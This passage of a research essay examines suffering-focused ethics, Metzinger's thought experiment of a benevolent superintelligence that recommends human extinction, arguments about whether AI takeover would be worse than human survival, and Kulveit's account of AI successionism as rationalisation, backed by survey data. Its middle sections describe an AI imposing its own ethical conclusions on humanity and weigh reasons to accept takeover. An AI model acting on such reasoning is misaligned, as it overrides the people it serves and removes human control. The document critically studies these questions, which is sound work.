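Knutsson finds it worse to kill people to make room for happier ones. Killing seems least objectionable to him when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder. But these examples don't fit Smart's case very well either, because most of the people the ruler would kill are neither in agony nor a threat to others.

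Knutsson also has a more radical answer, that happiness in the positive sense doesn't exist. When he examines his own best moments, he finds relief and perhaps excitement, but nothing above neutral. If that were true of everyone, a painless end would deprive nobody of anything good. Many people will feel sure it isn't true of them, and he admits he doesn't know what more to say to them.

His argument shows that traditional utilitarians can't dismiss negative utilitarianism on this ground alone, but it doesn't show that either theory is right. Someone who thinks that killing innocent people is wrong in itself can reject both. Johan Gustafsson later conceded that many objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts for traditional utilitarianism, but proposed new ones that he thinks do not. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*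 argues that the new objections have counterparts too.

Other philosophers have changed negative utilitarianism. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) bases it on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Many people with suffering-focused views are not strict negative utilitarians. They may give happiness some weight, or combine a special concern for suffering with an ordinary rule against murder.

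The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian who counts happiness as well as suffering, has written warmly about humanity stepping aside for better beings. He imagines a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". Yet Knutsson lists him among those who have used Smart's objection against suffering-focused theories. Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind, and Knutsson knows of nothing in which he defends killing anyone.

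### A superintelligence that recommends extinction

In the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's version, an AI with an argument takes the place of Smart's ruler with a weapon. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that is wiser than we are about ethics as well as science. It fully respects the values we gave it, so it is not misaligned.

The AI studies human values and finds that we consider it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier. It also finds that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, because they evolved to keep going rather than to judge their lives accurately. From these findings, and from the fact that nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist.

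Metzinger calls our resistance to this conclusion "existence bias", meaning that we will do almost anything to prolong our existence, even when it isn't in our interest. He expects people would immediately declare war on such an AI, however good its arguments.

He says the scenario is a tool for thinking, not a prediction. He accepts that its claim about suffering might be false, or that people might make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps with the AI's help. He notes that antinatalists generally don't demand that anyone be killed, and that their view implies only that humanity should end its existence peacefully.

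Metzinger leaves it unclear how far his AI would go. If it prevented people who wanted children from having them, that would be a takeover, even though its motives were kind, but it would not be one if the AI only presented its case and left the decision to us.

Lukas Gloor thinks that reducing suffering is extremely important, but in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* he doubts that an AI could simply discover the right ethics. Its makers would first have to decide what counts as ethics and how to resolve conflicts among our values. If the AI learned from what people choose, it could never conclude that their wish to live is a bias. If it worked out what wiser versions of us would want, the answer would depend on how it imagined them. So an AI that reached a conclusion most people reject, and couldn't persuade them by honest argument, might only be applying its designers'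 opinions.

Metzinger's AI is also idealised, so even a reader who found its reasoning convincing would learn nothing about the AI systems likely to seize power. Metzinger himself has long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because copying minds that suffer could greatly increase suffering in the universe.

### Why an AI civilisation might be worse

Smart's weapon leaves an empty world, but human extinction probably would not, and an AI takeover almost certainly would not. This is why Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding, who both give priority to reducing suffering, do not simply welcome either outcome. Knutsson collects several of their arguments.

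If only humans died, wild animals would have more room. Many species produce large numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth, often from hunger, disease or predators. Tomasik therefore thinks human extinction could mean more animals living and suffering in the wild. Vinding adds that if humanity survives, people might one day help wild animals. May's essay describes nature as harsh but much less cruel than humanity, and doesn't address these arguments.

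AI could also cause suffering beyond Earth. Tomasik thinks artificial general intelligence is the only known technology that is highly likely to cause complete human extinction. Unlike a pandemic, an AI could keep acting after humans were gone. With almost any large goal, it might spread through space to gather resources and create vast numbers of sentient beings, for example as workers or in simulations. If even a small share of them suffered, the total could far exceed all the suffering on Earth.

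For a person who cares only about suffering, a small chance that an AI takeover spreads suffering across the galaxy can outweigh a large chance that it ends suffering. Suppose that human survival would involve 40 units of suffering on Earth, while a takeover has a 90% chance of leading to no suffering and a 10% chance of leading to 10,000 units across the galaxy. The expected suffering from the takeover is 1,000 units, 25 times as much as from human survival. This person should therefore try hard to prevent the takeover, even though it would probably lead to less suffering than human survival.

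However, humans might spread through space too, and take factory farming or something worse with them. Human extinction without AI would rule that out, unless another civilisation evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere. So the relevant comparison may be between a galaxy settled by humans and one settled by AI. Tomasik discusses this comparison under the heading "Would a human-inspired AI or rogue AI cause more suffering?", and concern about suffering doesn't by itself determine which would be worse. If a suffering-focused person thought the two about equally bad, she would have reason to work on making any powerful AI less likely to cause suffering, whoever ended up in control.

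Someone who wants to reduce suffering also has cooperative reasons to oppose a takeover. Most people want humanity to survive, and working against them would make her enemies of nearly everyone, including people who might otherwise help her. Tomasik thinks she will do better by accommodating what others value, in the hope that they will accommodate her. Gloor similarly says that people concerned about suffering should support an AI future that appeals to as many people as possible, contains comparatively little suffering and has safeguards against disaster. He says the need for broad appeal most probably rules out universal antinatalism.

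Knutsson adds a stranger argument, based on ideas from Caspar Oesterheld. On some theories of rational choice, you should treat your decision as evidence of what others who think as you do will decide, even if you can't influence them. The universe may be large enough to contain many such agents, with many different values. If you decide to override everyone else's wishes for the sake of your own ideals, you should expect more of these agents to do the same for ideals you would hate. You might therefore do better, by your own standards, if you refrain.

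This last argument will persuade only people who accept an unusual theory of choice. The more ordinary case for cooperation applies only to people who need others' goodwill. A strict negative utilitarian who was certain that humans would spread more suffering than AI, and who no longer needed anyone's help, would have little reason to resist a takeover.

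## Is accepting AI replacement a rationalisation?

Many arguments for welcoming the replacement of humanity have obvious gaps, such as the step from "inevitable" to "good", yet intelligent people still find them attractive. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Jan Kulveit argues that this is because people who build or expect powerful AI feel torn about it, and ideas that relieve this feeling will spread whether or not they are true.

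Kulveit's essay is about why people might want to believe successionist ideologies. He believes these ideologies are "both false and dangerous", but he leaves most of the arguments against them to a short appendix.

### How a comforting idea spreads

His account runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people hold beliefs about AI that clash. An engineer might think that she is a good person and also that her work could kill everyone.
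2. The clash is unpleasant. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance.
3. People constantly recombine old ideas in their heads and in conversation, and most of the combinations go nowhere.
4. A combination that removes the discomfort is more likely to catch on, even if it is false.
5. If enough people are uncomfortable, some combination of this kind will spread, though it is hard to predict which one.

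Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people who are socially close to AI developers, and to grow as very powerful AI gets nearer. He describes the clash using predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. One reader objected that "I am the hero of this story" is a wish, not a prediction, and wondered how much ordinary motivated reasoning would explain without a theory of how ideas spread.

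Rationalisation would explain a good deal, but how ideas spread matters too. Suppose ten arguments about AI circulate in an office, and people repeat only the four that make them feel better. A new recruit might weigh those four honestly and still be misled, because she never hears the other six. An idea can therefore be popular because it is comforting, even if some of the people who believe it have reasoned well.

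Kulveit lists five sources of tension:

- Most builders know the arguments that AI could be disastrous and speed it up anyway, though nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story.
- Becoming obsolete is sad even if nobody dies, because people value their achievements and their relevance.
- A future without anything of value is so dreadful to think about that people look for reasons to dismiss it or see it differently.
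- People want to be on the winning side, so they are tempted to embrace whatever looks inevitable.
- A few centuries of experience have taught people that technology makes life better, and warnings about AI contradict this.

An ideology that removed all this tension would make AI workers heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future. Kulveit thinks people will build one from four kinds of existing material, beginning with ideas that devalue humanity. If people are cruel, irrational and bound to suffer, replacing them seems less tragic. He cites a post in which Daniel Faggella, who wants AI to be a "worthy successor", dismissed a future of "dumb apes forever". Guilt about what people have done to animals and the environment can similarly make our replacement seem fair.

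Other ideas raise the status of AI as our successor. Many people in the West grew up admiring civil-rights activists, which gives the charge of speciesism much of its force. Comparing AI systems to our children also raises their status. Ethics is so difficult that people can find a plausible argument for almost any conclusion, and few have the training to spot bad arguments. Stories of unstoppable progress make our replacement look like destiny instead of defeat. The last kind of idea Kulveit describes celebrates power and speed. He points out that Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" paraphrases Filippo Marinetti, who wrote the *Manifesto of Futurism* and co-wrote the *Fascist Manifesto*.

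AI systems may spread some of these ideas themselves. Chatbots that claim to be conscious can win sympathy and resources from their users, but companies often train their models to deny consciousness. Kulveit thinks the overall effect is unclear.

Devaluing humanity is a special case because the comforting inference is partly sound. If a human-run future is worth less, losing it is less bad. So the comfort doesn't show that the logic is mistaken. Accepting replacement is a rationalisation if the low estimate of humanity came from the wish to feel better rather than from evidence.

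### Builders who need to justify their work

People who build AI have to justify their work to themselves. Successionism would let them do this, but Kulveit says it is less common than other justifications. Builders could also tell themselves that responsible people should build AI first, that safety researchers need to be close to the most advanced systems, or that the risk is not very high.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, reported the first of these justifications among his former colleagues. According to Fortune (2026), he said they understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. This justification requires a low opinion of other companies, but not of humanity.

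The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has gone to Silicon Valley's parties and conferences and conducted off-the-record interviews there, also describes successionism as a minority view. In a podcast episode that Qureshi introduces, she recalls a man whose greater worry was that humans would stay in charge ("what if the monkeys are still running the show?"). She doesn't think this belief is common in the AI labs.

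Teslo has overheard people say that they wouldn't mind humanity dying out if something better replaced it. She doesn't think the position is popular either. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote, and she doesn't name the speakers or explain how she came to hear them. Her testimony and Sun's are good evidence that some people say this, but they can't show how many do, or whether those people believe it because it is comforting.

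Some AI builders may feel no conflict. Coxon said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". A commenter under Kulveit's essay suspected that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness he describes, because they assume that progress is good and don't seriously consider the downsides. In the interviews for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), many participants favoured unrestricted AI development and treated morality as a solved problem or as outside the scope of technology. People who think like this may have no conflict to rationalise, or they may have already rationalised it away.

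Some findings from the same interviews are closer to what Kulveit describes. Participants who stressed AI's moral benefits often presented it as a solution to the harm humans do, rather than as a direct source of good. Participants also tended to emphasise either the benefits or the risks, but not both. They may have dropped whichever side made them uncomfortable, or they may just have reached different conclusions.

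Others live with the conflict. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes AI practitioners worn out by arguing for fairness in organisations focused on performance and speed. One said that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery". The study attributes their fatigue to cognitive dissonance. Although they were concerned about biased software rather than extinction, they had kept their values despite the strain.

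Psychologists have long thought that people change their beliefs to fit what they have done mainly when they chose to act against those beliefs, because they then have nobody else to blame. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, for which 39 laboratories recruited 4,898 participants. Two groups of students wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually a rise in tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse and told the other to start. A third group suggested other topics for the university to look into.

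| Group | Average shift towards the policy | How conflicted they felt (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to start | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics | 0.47 | 1.89 |

The students the experimenters had reminded felt freer, but this made almost no difference to their opinions. Arguing for the policy did have a fairly small effect. Those who did so freely shifted about 0.3 standard deviations further than the third group.

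It is also doubtful that they changed their minds to relieve discomfort. Among the students who were free to refuse, those who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test the role of feelings, and a student who hated the policy would naturally both dislike praising it and go on hating it. Another possibility is that the students persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. If so, an engineer who spends years explaining why her company should build AI might come to believe it without ever having had a guilty conscience. (A five-minute exercise about tuition fees is admittedly a long way from a career.)

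### Despair and the softening of a loss

Most people who expect powerful AI are not building it, so they have no actions of their own to excuse. But they may still feel better about humans losing control if they decide that control was never worth much.

There is some evidence that people rationalise political outcomes they think are likely. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each questionnaire gave an invented expert forecast, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush, and then asked how desirable each man's presidency would be. Republicans rated Gore more highly when he seemed more likely to win, and Democrats rated him lower when he seemed more likely to lose. Democrats also rated Bush more highly when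 he seemed more likely to win, but this effect was weaker and might have been due to chance. People who supported neither party showed no clear change.

A forecast also shows how popular each candidate is, which might have influenced people directly. So Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition fees. Some read about a very large change and others about a small one. The students rated a large increase as less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large cut as less desirable when it was less likely. Likelihood did not affect their ratings of small changes.

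If people react to AI in the same way, someone might be horrified by an AI takeover when she thinks it has a 20% chance of happening, then decide that humans aren't so valuable once she thinks the chance is 80%. This would be a mistake, because a higher chance of losing a leg doesn't make the leg any less useful. But the students still preferred a fee cut to a fee increase, so people can rationalise an outcome without welcoming it.

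The effect may be stronger once an unwelcome change has happened. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes three field studies by Kristin Laurin. In San Francisco, people surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favourably than people surveyed just before. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers lowered their estimates of how much they had smoked in those places. Americans reported more positive attitudes to Donald Trump's presidency once he took office, even if they had wanted someone else and thought he performed badly at his inauguration. If this carries over to AI, people might object less to each step in a gradual loss of influence after it happened than they would have before.

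The resigned lab employee whom Teslo describes was a builder, but he sounded more like one of the despairing. He called permanent rule by AI "not my preferred outcome", which suggests he had not fully rationalised it, since he would then presumably have preferred it. His certainty that nobody can stop superintelligence is the part of his view most open to doubt.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay compared this kind of resignation to the ways people cope with death. People accept death as inevitable, avoid thinking about it or decide that it gives life meaning, and the commenter called all three distortions. Another reasonably replied that seeing death as inevitable is accurate. AI takeover, unlike death, isn't certain, so anyone who accepts it as inevitable needs evidence.

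### Could the diagnosis discredit any belief?

Even if Kulveit is right about why someone accepts replacement, that person may still be correct. A man who can't afford a house has a motive to believe that prices will fall, and sometimes they do. His motive is a good reason to judge his belief by his evidence rather than his confidence.

One commenter thought Kulveit's account could undermine nearly all beliefs, because it explains beliefs by the discomfort they relieve and leaves out the possibility that people reasoned their way to them. The commenter noted that the economist Tyler Cowen has similarly explained belief in catastrophic AI risk by saying that people enjoy feeling they have an important secret. This may be true of a few people, but it hardly explains why most thoughtful people worry about AI.

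Kulveit replied that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving discomfort. The idea that you should stop at a red light, for example, spreads because it is useful. He argued that successionism doesn't help people predict or do anything, so something else must explain its appeal, and he doesn't think its arguments are good enough to do so. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of it he discusses. Shiller and Tännsjö are philosophers who look favourably on replacement, but Kulveit may not have had their gentler versions in mind. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on the arguments for successionism being bad, which his essay does little to show.

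Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that it was bad form to psychoanalyse political opponents before answering their arguments. He thought someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety, and saw Kulveit's as a new weapon in a conflict where each side already explained away the other's views. Kulveit answered that he had notes for a piece on belief in AI doom, and conceded that he could have used several examples instead of one. He added that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of what the ideology is. This rather supports Ngo, because a method that weakens true and false beliefs alike may help someone win an argument but doesn't show whether they are right.

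The same thread contains a small example of what worried Ngo. A commenter had turned Kulveit's replies to successionism into slogans, including "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism". After reading Ngo's comment, they felt bad about "essentially manufacturing ammunition". Someone else replied that humanity has to win a fight to survive and needs good ammunition for it.

People who want humans to stay in control have motives too. As humans, they benefit from that control, and some earn their living by warning about AI. The reader who questioned Kulveit's use of predictive processing wondered whether believing that doom is very likely might itself be comforting, because further bad news hurts less and failure no longer seems to be your fault.

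People may favour human control partly because it is what we have now. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test for this kind of bias, in which people who oppose a change in one direction consider whether they would welcome a change in the other. For example, someone who doesn't want AI to have more influence over government should ask whether she wants it to have less than it has today. If she dislikes both, she needs a reason to think that today's level is about right. She may have one, since it could be much easier to give AI more power later than to take power back.

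People can form a low opinion of humans for reasons that have nothing to do with comfort. In a survey experiment with more than 11,000 respondents in Austria, Germany and elsewhere, people became more worried about discrimination by human recruiters if they had first thought about decisions made by AI. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* attributes this to people comparing humans with AI. Someone who works with AI all day might notice human failings in the same way, without needing to excuse her job.

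Disagreements about AI may also be mostly about what will happen. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast and finds that they differ mainly over causes and forecasts, not morality. But it makes no claims about why the speakers argue as they do, and someone who had talked herself into optimism would probably also express it as a forecast.

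Finally, some doubters have little to gain from their views. Davidson published his doubts about human rulers where many readers work to prevent AI takeover, and saying that a human takeover might be worse is not an obvious way to advance a career in AI safety. In the thread under Kulveit's essay, a commenter argued that humans will probably destroy themselves without powerful AI, so it would be better to build something that could outlive us. The commenter pointed out that they do not work in AI and so lack a builder's temptations, though they might still be consoling themselves about a loss they expect.

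### Signs of rationalisation

Kulveit suggests being suspicious of any surprisingly elegant way out of the tension about AI, especially one that makes you look enlightened or heroic. This is sensible advice for examining your own beliefs. To judge someone else's, it helps to know more about how they got there:

- Did the conclusion come before the argument? If someone loses an argument and replaces it with a new one for exactly the same conclusion, it probably did.
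- Did the belief change when the person's interests or expectations changed, without new evidence about whether the outcome would be good?
- Would the person accept the conclusion if it were inconvenient? Someone who says that humans are too cruel to deserve the future could consider whether she would say so if it meant giving up her job.

Elon Musk's remarks about bootloaders do poorly on the second of these questions. In 2014 he hoped that humans were more than a bootloader for superintelligence. By this October, when he was building advanced AI himself, he was describing its spread to the stars as a success. He had come to think this outcome much more likely, and his opinion of it seems to have improved, much as partisans warmed to a candidate who was likely to win. However, he still wants people to survive, so he may have softened only his view of losing control. A good way to test whether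 he would hold his new view when it didn't suit him would be to ask if he would still call it a success if a rival company's AI reached the stars and his own never did.

Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone passes that test more clearly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had a financial reason to keep believing that the company was acting responsibly, at least for another two months. He did gain a great deal of attention, as his resignation post had over 115 million views within days. Quitting can also end a builder's inner conflict, and someone who has given up that much money has a reason to keep believing that it was necessary. The sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere when he resigned, but weaker evidence that he would now notice if he were wrong.

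## Is there evidence that doubting humanity weakens resolve?

People seem to mind human extinction less if they expect less of the future. But there is little evidence that changing how much they think is at stake changes how much they want society to do to prevent extinction. The relevant experiments were not designed to lower anyone's opinion of humanity, so they only indirectly test whether doubting humanity weakens resolve.

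### Hopes for the future and the badness of extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. People who expected a better future if humanity survived tended to judge extinction as worse. The correlation was 0.51, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

This fits Kulveit's remark that it is less dreadful to risk losing a bad state. But someone might expect a bad future, for example because of climate change, without thinking badly of people. Temperament may also explain part of the link, since people who were more optimistic in general judged extinction to be worse.

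On average, the same people expected the future to be about as good as the present, but they still felt strongly that extinction needs to be prevented, scoring 6.0 out of 7 on that question.

Schubert and colleagues then ran an experiment based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who think the step from 80% to everyone is worse than the step from nobody to 80% find extinction "uniquely bad", presumably because survivors of the 80% catastrophe could rebuild.

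Some participants got no further information. Others read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived. A third group read that this future would be long and also better than today in every way, without war, crime or sadness.

| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | No further information | Reminder of the long term | Promise of a utopia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
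| American adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |

In both samples of adults, promising a utopia added about 27 percentage points to the effect of the reminder. So how good people expect the future to be affects how they judge its loss.

However, no group read that the future would be bleak. Telling people that humans will go on waging wars and running factory farms might not produce a matching fall in the share who find extinction uniquely bad. Only about a fifth of adults held that view without prompting, so the share had little room to fall.

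Most people apparently objected to the deaths more than to the lost future. When the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 47%. The rise among Americans was smaller and might have been due to chance. Someone who mainly objects to the killing would still have that reason to resist a lethal AI takeover, even with a low opinion of humanity's future.

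People who work to prevent extinction may be more susceptible to the argument. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 in the group given no further information who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. If the value of the future motivates them, an argument that humans will waste it could weaken their motivation more than most people's. This is a guess based on a very small sample, and the experiment did not present them with such an argument.

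### From judgement to priorities

More recent surveys suggest that few people would welcome human extinction, though a fair number say they are neutral about it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within the next 100 years.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
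| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, July 2022 (185 people) | 69% | 25% | 7% |
| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| US, March 2024 (251 people) | 66% | 27% | 7% |

The people who chose "neither" came closest to indifference, but their answers do not show whether they thought badly of humanity. The question also did not mention AI taking our place.

In the 2022 US sample, 63% of respondents agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority when asked about it on its own. When the 2024 sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

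Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people, which made the much larger stakes of extinction easier to see. Everyone then said how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. Considering the city first lowered the median answer from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants chose between spending resources on extinction risks and on five everyday issues, the two groups scored almost the same, 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3.

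In the other experiment, some of 568 Americans received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, including the lesson that even an unlikely risk can deserve priority if the stakes are high enough. Their priorities did not change either. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, which may have offset any extra weight they gave to the stakes.

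Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities about what to fund may be relatively fixed. If making the stakes look bigger doesn't change those priorities, making the stakes look smaller might not either, which counts somewhat against the worry that doubting humanity weakens resolve. An argument about human cruelty could change what someone says about extinction without changing what she would fund.

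The evidence is weaker than it looks. Neither exercise changed how much people valued humanity, and a few minutes online are hardly comparable to years among friends who think humans don't deserve the future. The first experiment also had too few participants to rule out a small effect. The true change could plausibly have been anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.3 points.

### Would the public accept AI rule?

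Polls on AI itself find much less neutrality. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll by Blue Rose Research of slightly more than 2,000 people chosen to represent American adults. The firm asked them about futures that AI companies present as success, such as a world where nobody has to work.

- 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
- 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively.
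- 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions.
- 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

These are Teslo's summaries of the questions. The 41% who did not reject AI rule did not necessarily favour it. On the question about a world without work, for instance, 65% were opposed, 20% were in favour and 15% were unsure.

Concern for AI does not seem to make most people willing to be ruled by it. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute in which 71% of Americans said sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment and 85% said AIs should remain subservient to humans. If the same people answered both questions, at least 56% held both views.

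Fear of what people will do can also coexist with support for limits on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. But fearing that some people will misuse AI is much weaker than misanthropy, and the overall percentages don't show whether those who trusted people least were the most supportive of safety standards.

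Other polls this autumn found broadly similar views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That seems at odds with the 58% who would press Blue Rose Research's button, though perhaps people choose a slowdown when a poll offers that option.

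All these answers take little effort to give. Someone who says they would press a hypothetical button may never write to a politician, so the polls are better evidence that people dislike AI rule than that they will work to prevent it.

### How common is acceptance among people who work on AI?

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly collected predictions, which reveal little about what outcomes the researchers would accept. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) describes a 2022 survey in which researchers divided 100% of probability among five outcomes of advanced AI, from a very good one in which humanity soon flourishes far more than today to one labelled "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median researcher put 5% on the worst outcome. But someone who thought extinction would be fine if a better successor took over had no obvious way to say so,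 because the label classed extinction as extremely bad. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues also gathered predictions, about the pace and effects of AI progress, from 2,778 researchers in October 2023.

A survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) comes closer to measuring resolve. More than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Widespread indifference therefore seems unlikely, though researchers could want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to takeover.

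For people in AI safety, the figure in circulation is a guess. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher still inside AI companies. Teslo was new to San Francisco, and the figure could easily be far off. Nor does it measure doubt about humanity. A person might favour handing power to a trusted AI because she thinks it the only way to avoid a war between AI-armed states, and Teslo herself thinks most people who favour handover want humanity to survive. (Whether handover is a kind of complacency is a separate dispute.)

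Public statements by prominent people suggest that a low opinion of humans is not the main thing dividing optimists from pessimists. The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a claim about causes or a value judgement. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, looking for the disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts and 11% values.

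The optimists' leading argument, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Another was that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed by people and did not evolve. Both are reasons to think that a takeover won't happen, and neither implies that one would be acceptable. The study's comparison of Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, found that both treated human extinction as unacceptable.

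Podcast guests are not a random sample of people who work on AI, and they may keep unpopular values to themselves. The language models tried to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, but they could not detect views that speakers deliberately hid.

### Other reasons for doing little

Someone who doubts humanity may do nothing about AI takeover for an unrelated reason, most obviously that she doesn't believe in the risk. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from a survey that researchers mostly aren't concerned. One respondent feared what "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would do with AI, but was not worried about a superintelligence going rogue. A survey measuring both attitudes would count this person as distrustful of people and relaxed about takeover. Enough respondents like that would produce a correlation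 between the two attitudes even if neither caused the other.

Fatalism is another possible reason for inaction. Coleman and colleagues asked participants who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, and they rated governments 5.8 out of 7 and typical citizens only 3.0. A person who admires humanity but thinks she has no influence may do just as little as a misanthrope. The resigned lab employee who told Teslo that nobody could stop superintelligence seems to be an example of this.

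Money and social ties matter too. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, a movement influential in AI safety, has become too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. If so, the movement's members might hesitate to oppose those companies whatever they thought of human nature. Teslo describes a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team who expects AI to leave nearly everyone unemployable and says people should be angry with him. This didn't trouble him, because he lives in "a bubble" and won't meet them. His calm seems to come more from his distance from these people than from contempt for them.

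AI companies may also lack an alternative to putting AI in charge. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most of their leaders know people do not want this, but have no other plan for a world with superintelligence. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligence.

Some people who doubt human values also work hard to prevent AI takeover. Davidson and Hubinger, for example, both lean towards AI in some comparisons with humans and still worry about what future AI systems might do. These cases show that doubt doesn't always destroy resolve, but they can't show how often it does, because people who lost interest would mostly have stopped writing about AI safety. The commenter who moved towards animal welfare after reading Barnett said so publicly, but others may have left without telling anyone.

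### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these surveys and experiments directly tests whether doubting humanity makes people do less about AI takeover. A test would have to change people's opinion of humanity at random and then measure what they do. Researchers could assign participants to read one of five texts:

- an article on an unrelated subject
- true accounts of human cruelty and short-sightedness
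- the same accounts, followed by an argument that AI would rule no worse
- the accounts and the argument, followed by a reminder that a takeover could kill the people the reader loves
- the reminder alone.

Researchers would first check that the accounts had lowered participants' opinion of people. Then they would ask about specific policies, such as a strict test for power-seeking behaviour that would delay new models by six months. They should score support for policies against AI seizing power separately from support for policies against people misusing AI. Reading about human cruelty might reduce one and increase the other, and a combined score would hide both effects.

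Participants should also have a chance to give up money or time, such as by donating part of their payment to an AI safety charity or spending ten minutes on a letter to a politician. Asking them again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

Suppose 60% of those who read the unrelated article support the strict test, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 55%. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

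n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530.

This is affordable with members of the public. It would be harder with AI researchers, whose resolve probably matters more. But a sample of researchers as large as Sandkühler and colleagues' 2,778 could detect a fall of just over five points if some read the unrelated article and the rest read the argument for AI rule.

A fall in support would confirm the psychological half of the worry, but it would not show that readers had become complacent, since some might have good reason to care less. The reminder helps distinguish these cases because it contains no new information. If it restored support among people who had read the argument, and did much less for people who had not, the argument had probably led readers to overlook something they already cared about. If support stayed low, readers might have changed their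 minds about what was at stake, and researchers would have to ask them what they now believed.

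## How have AI safety researchers answered the worry?

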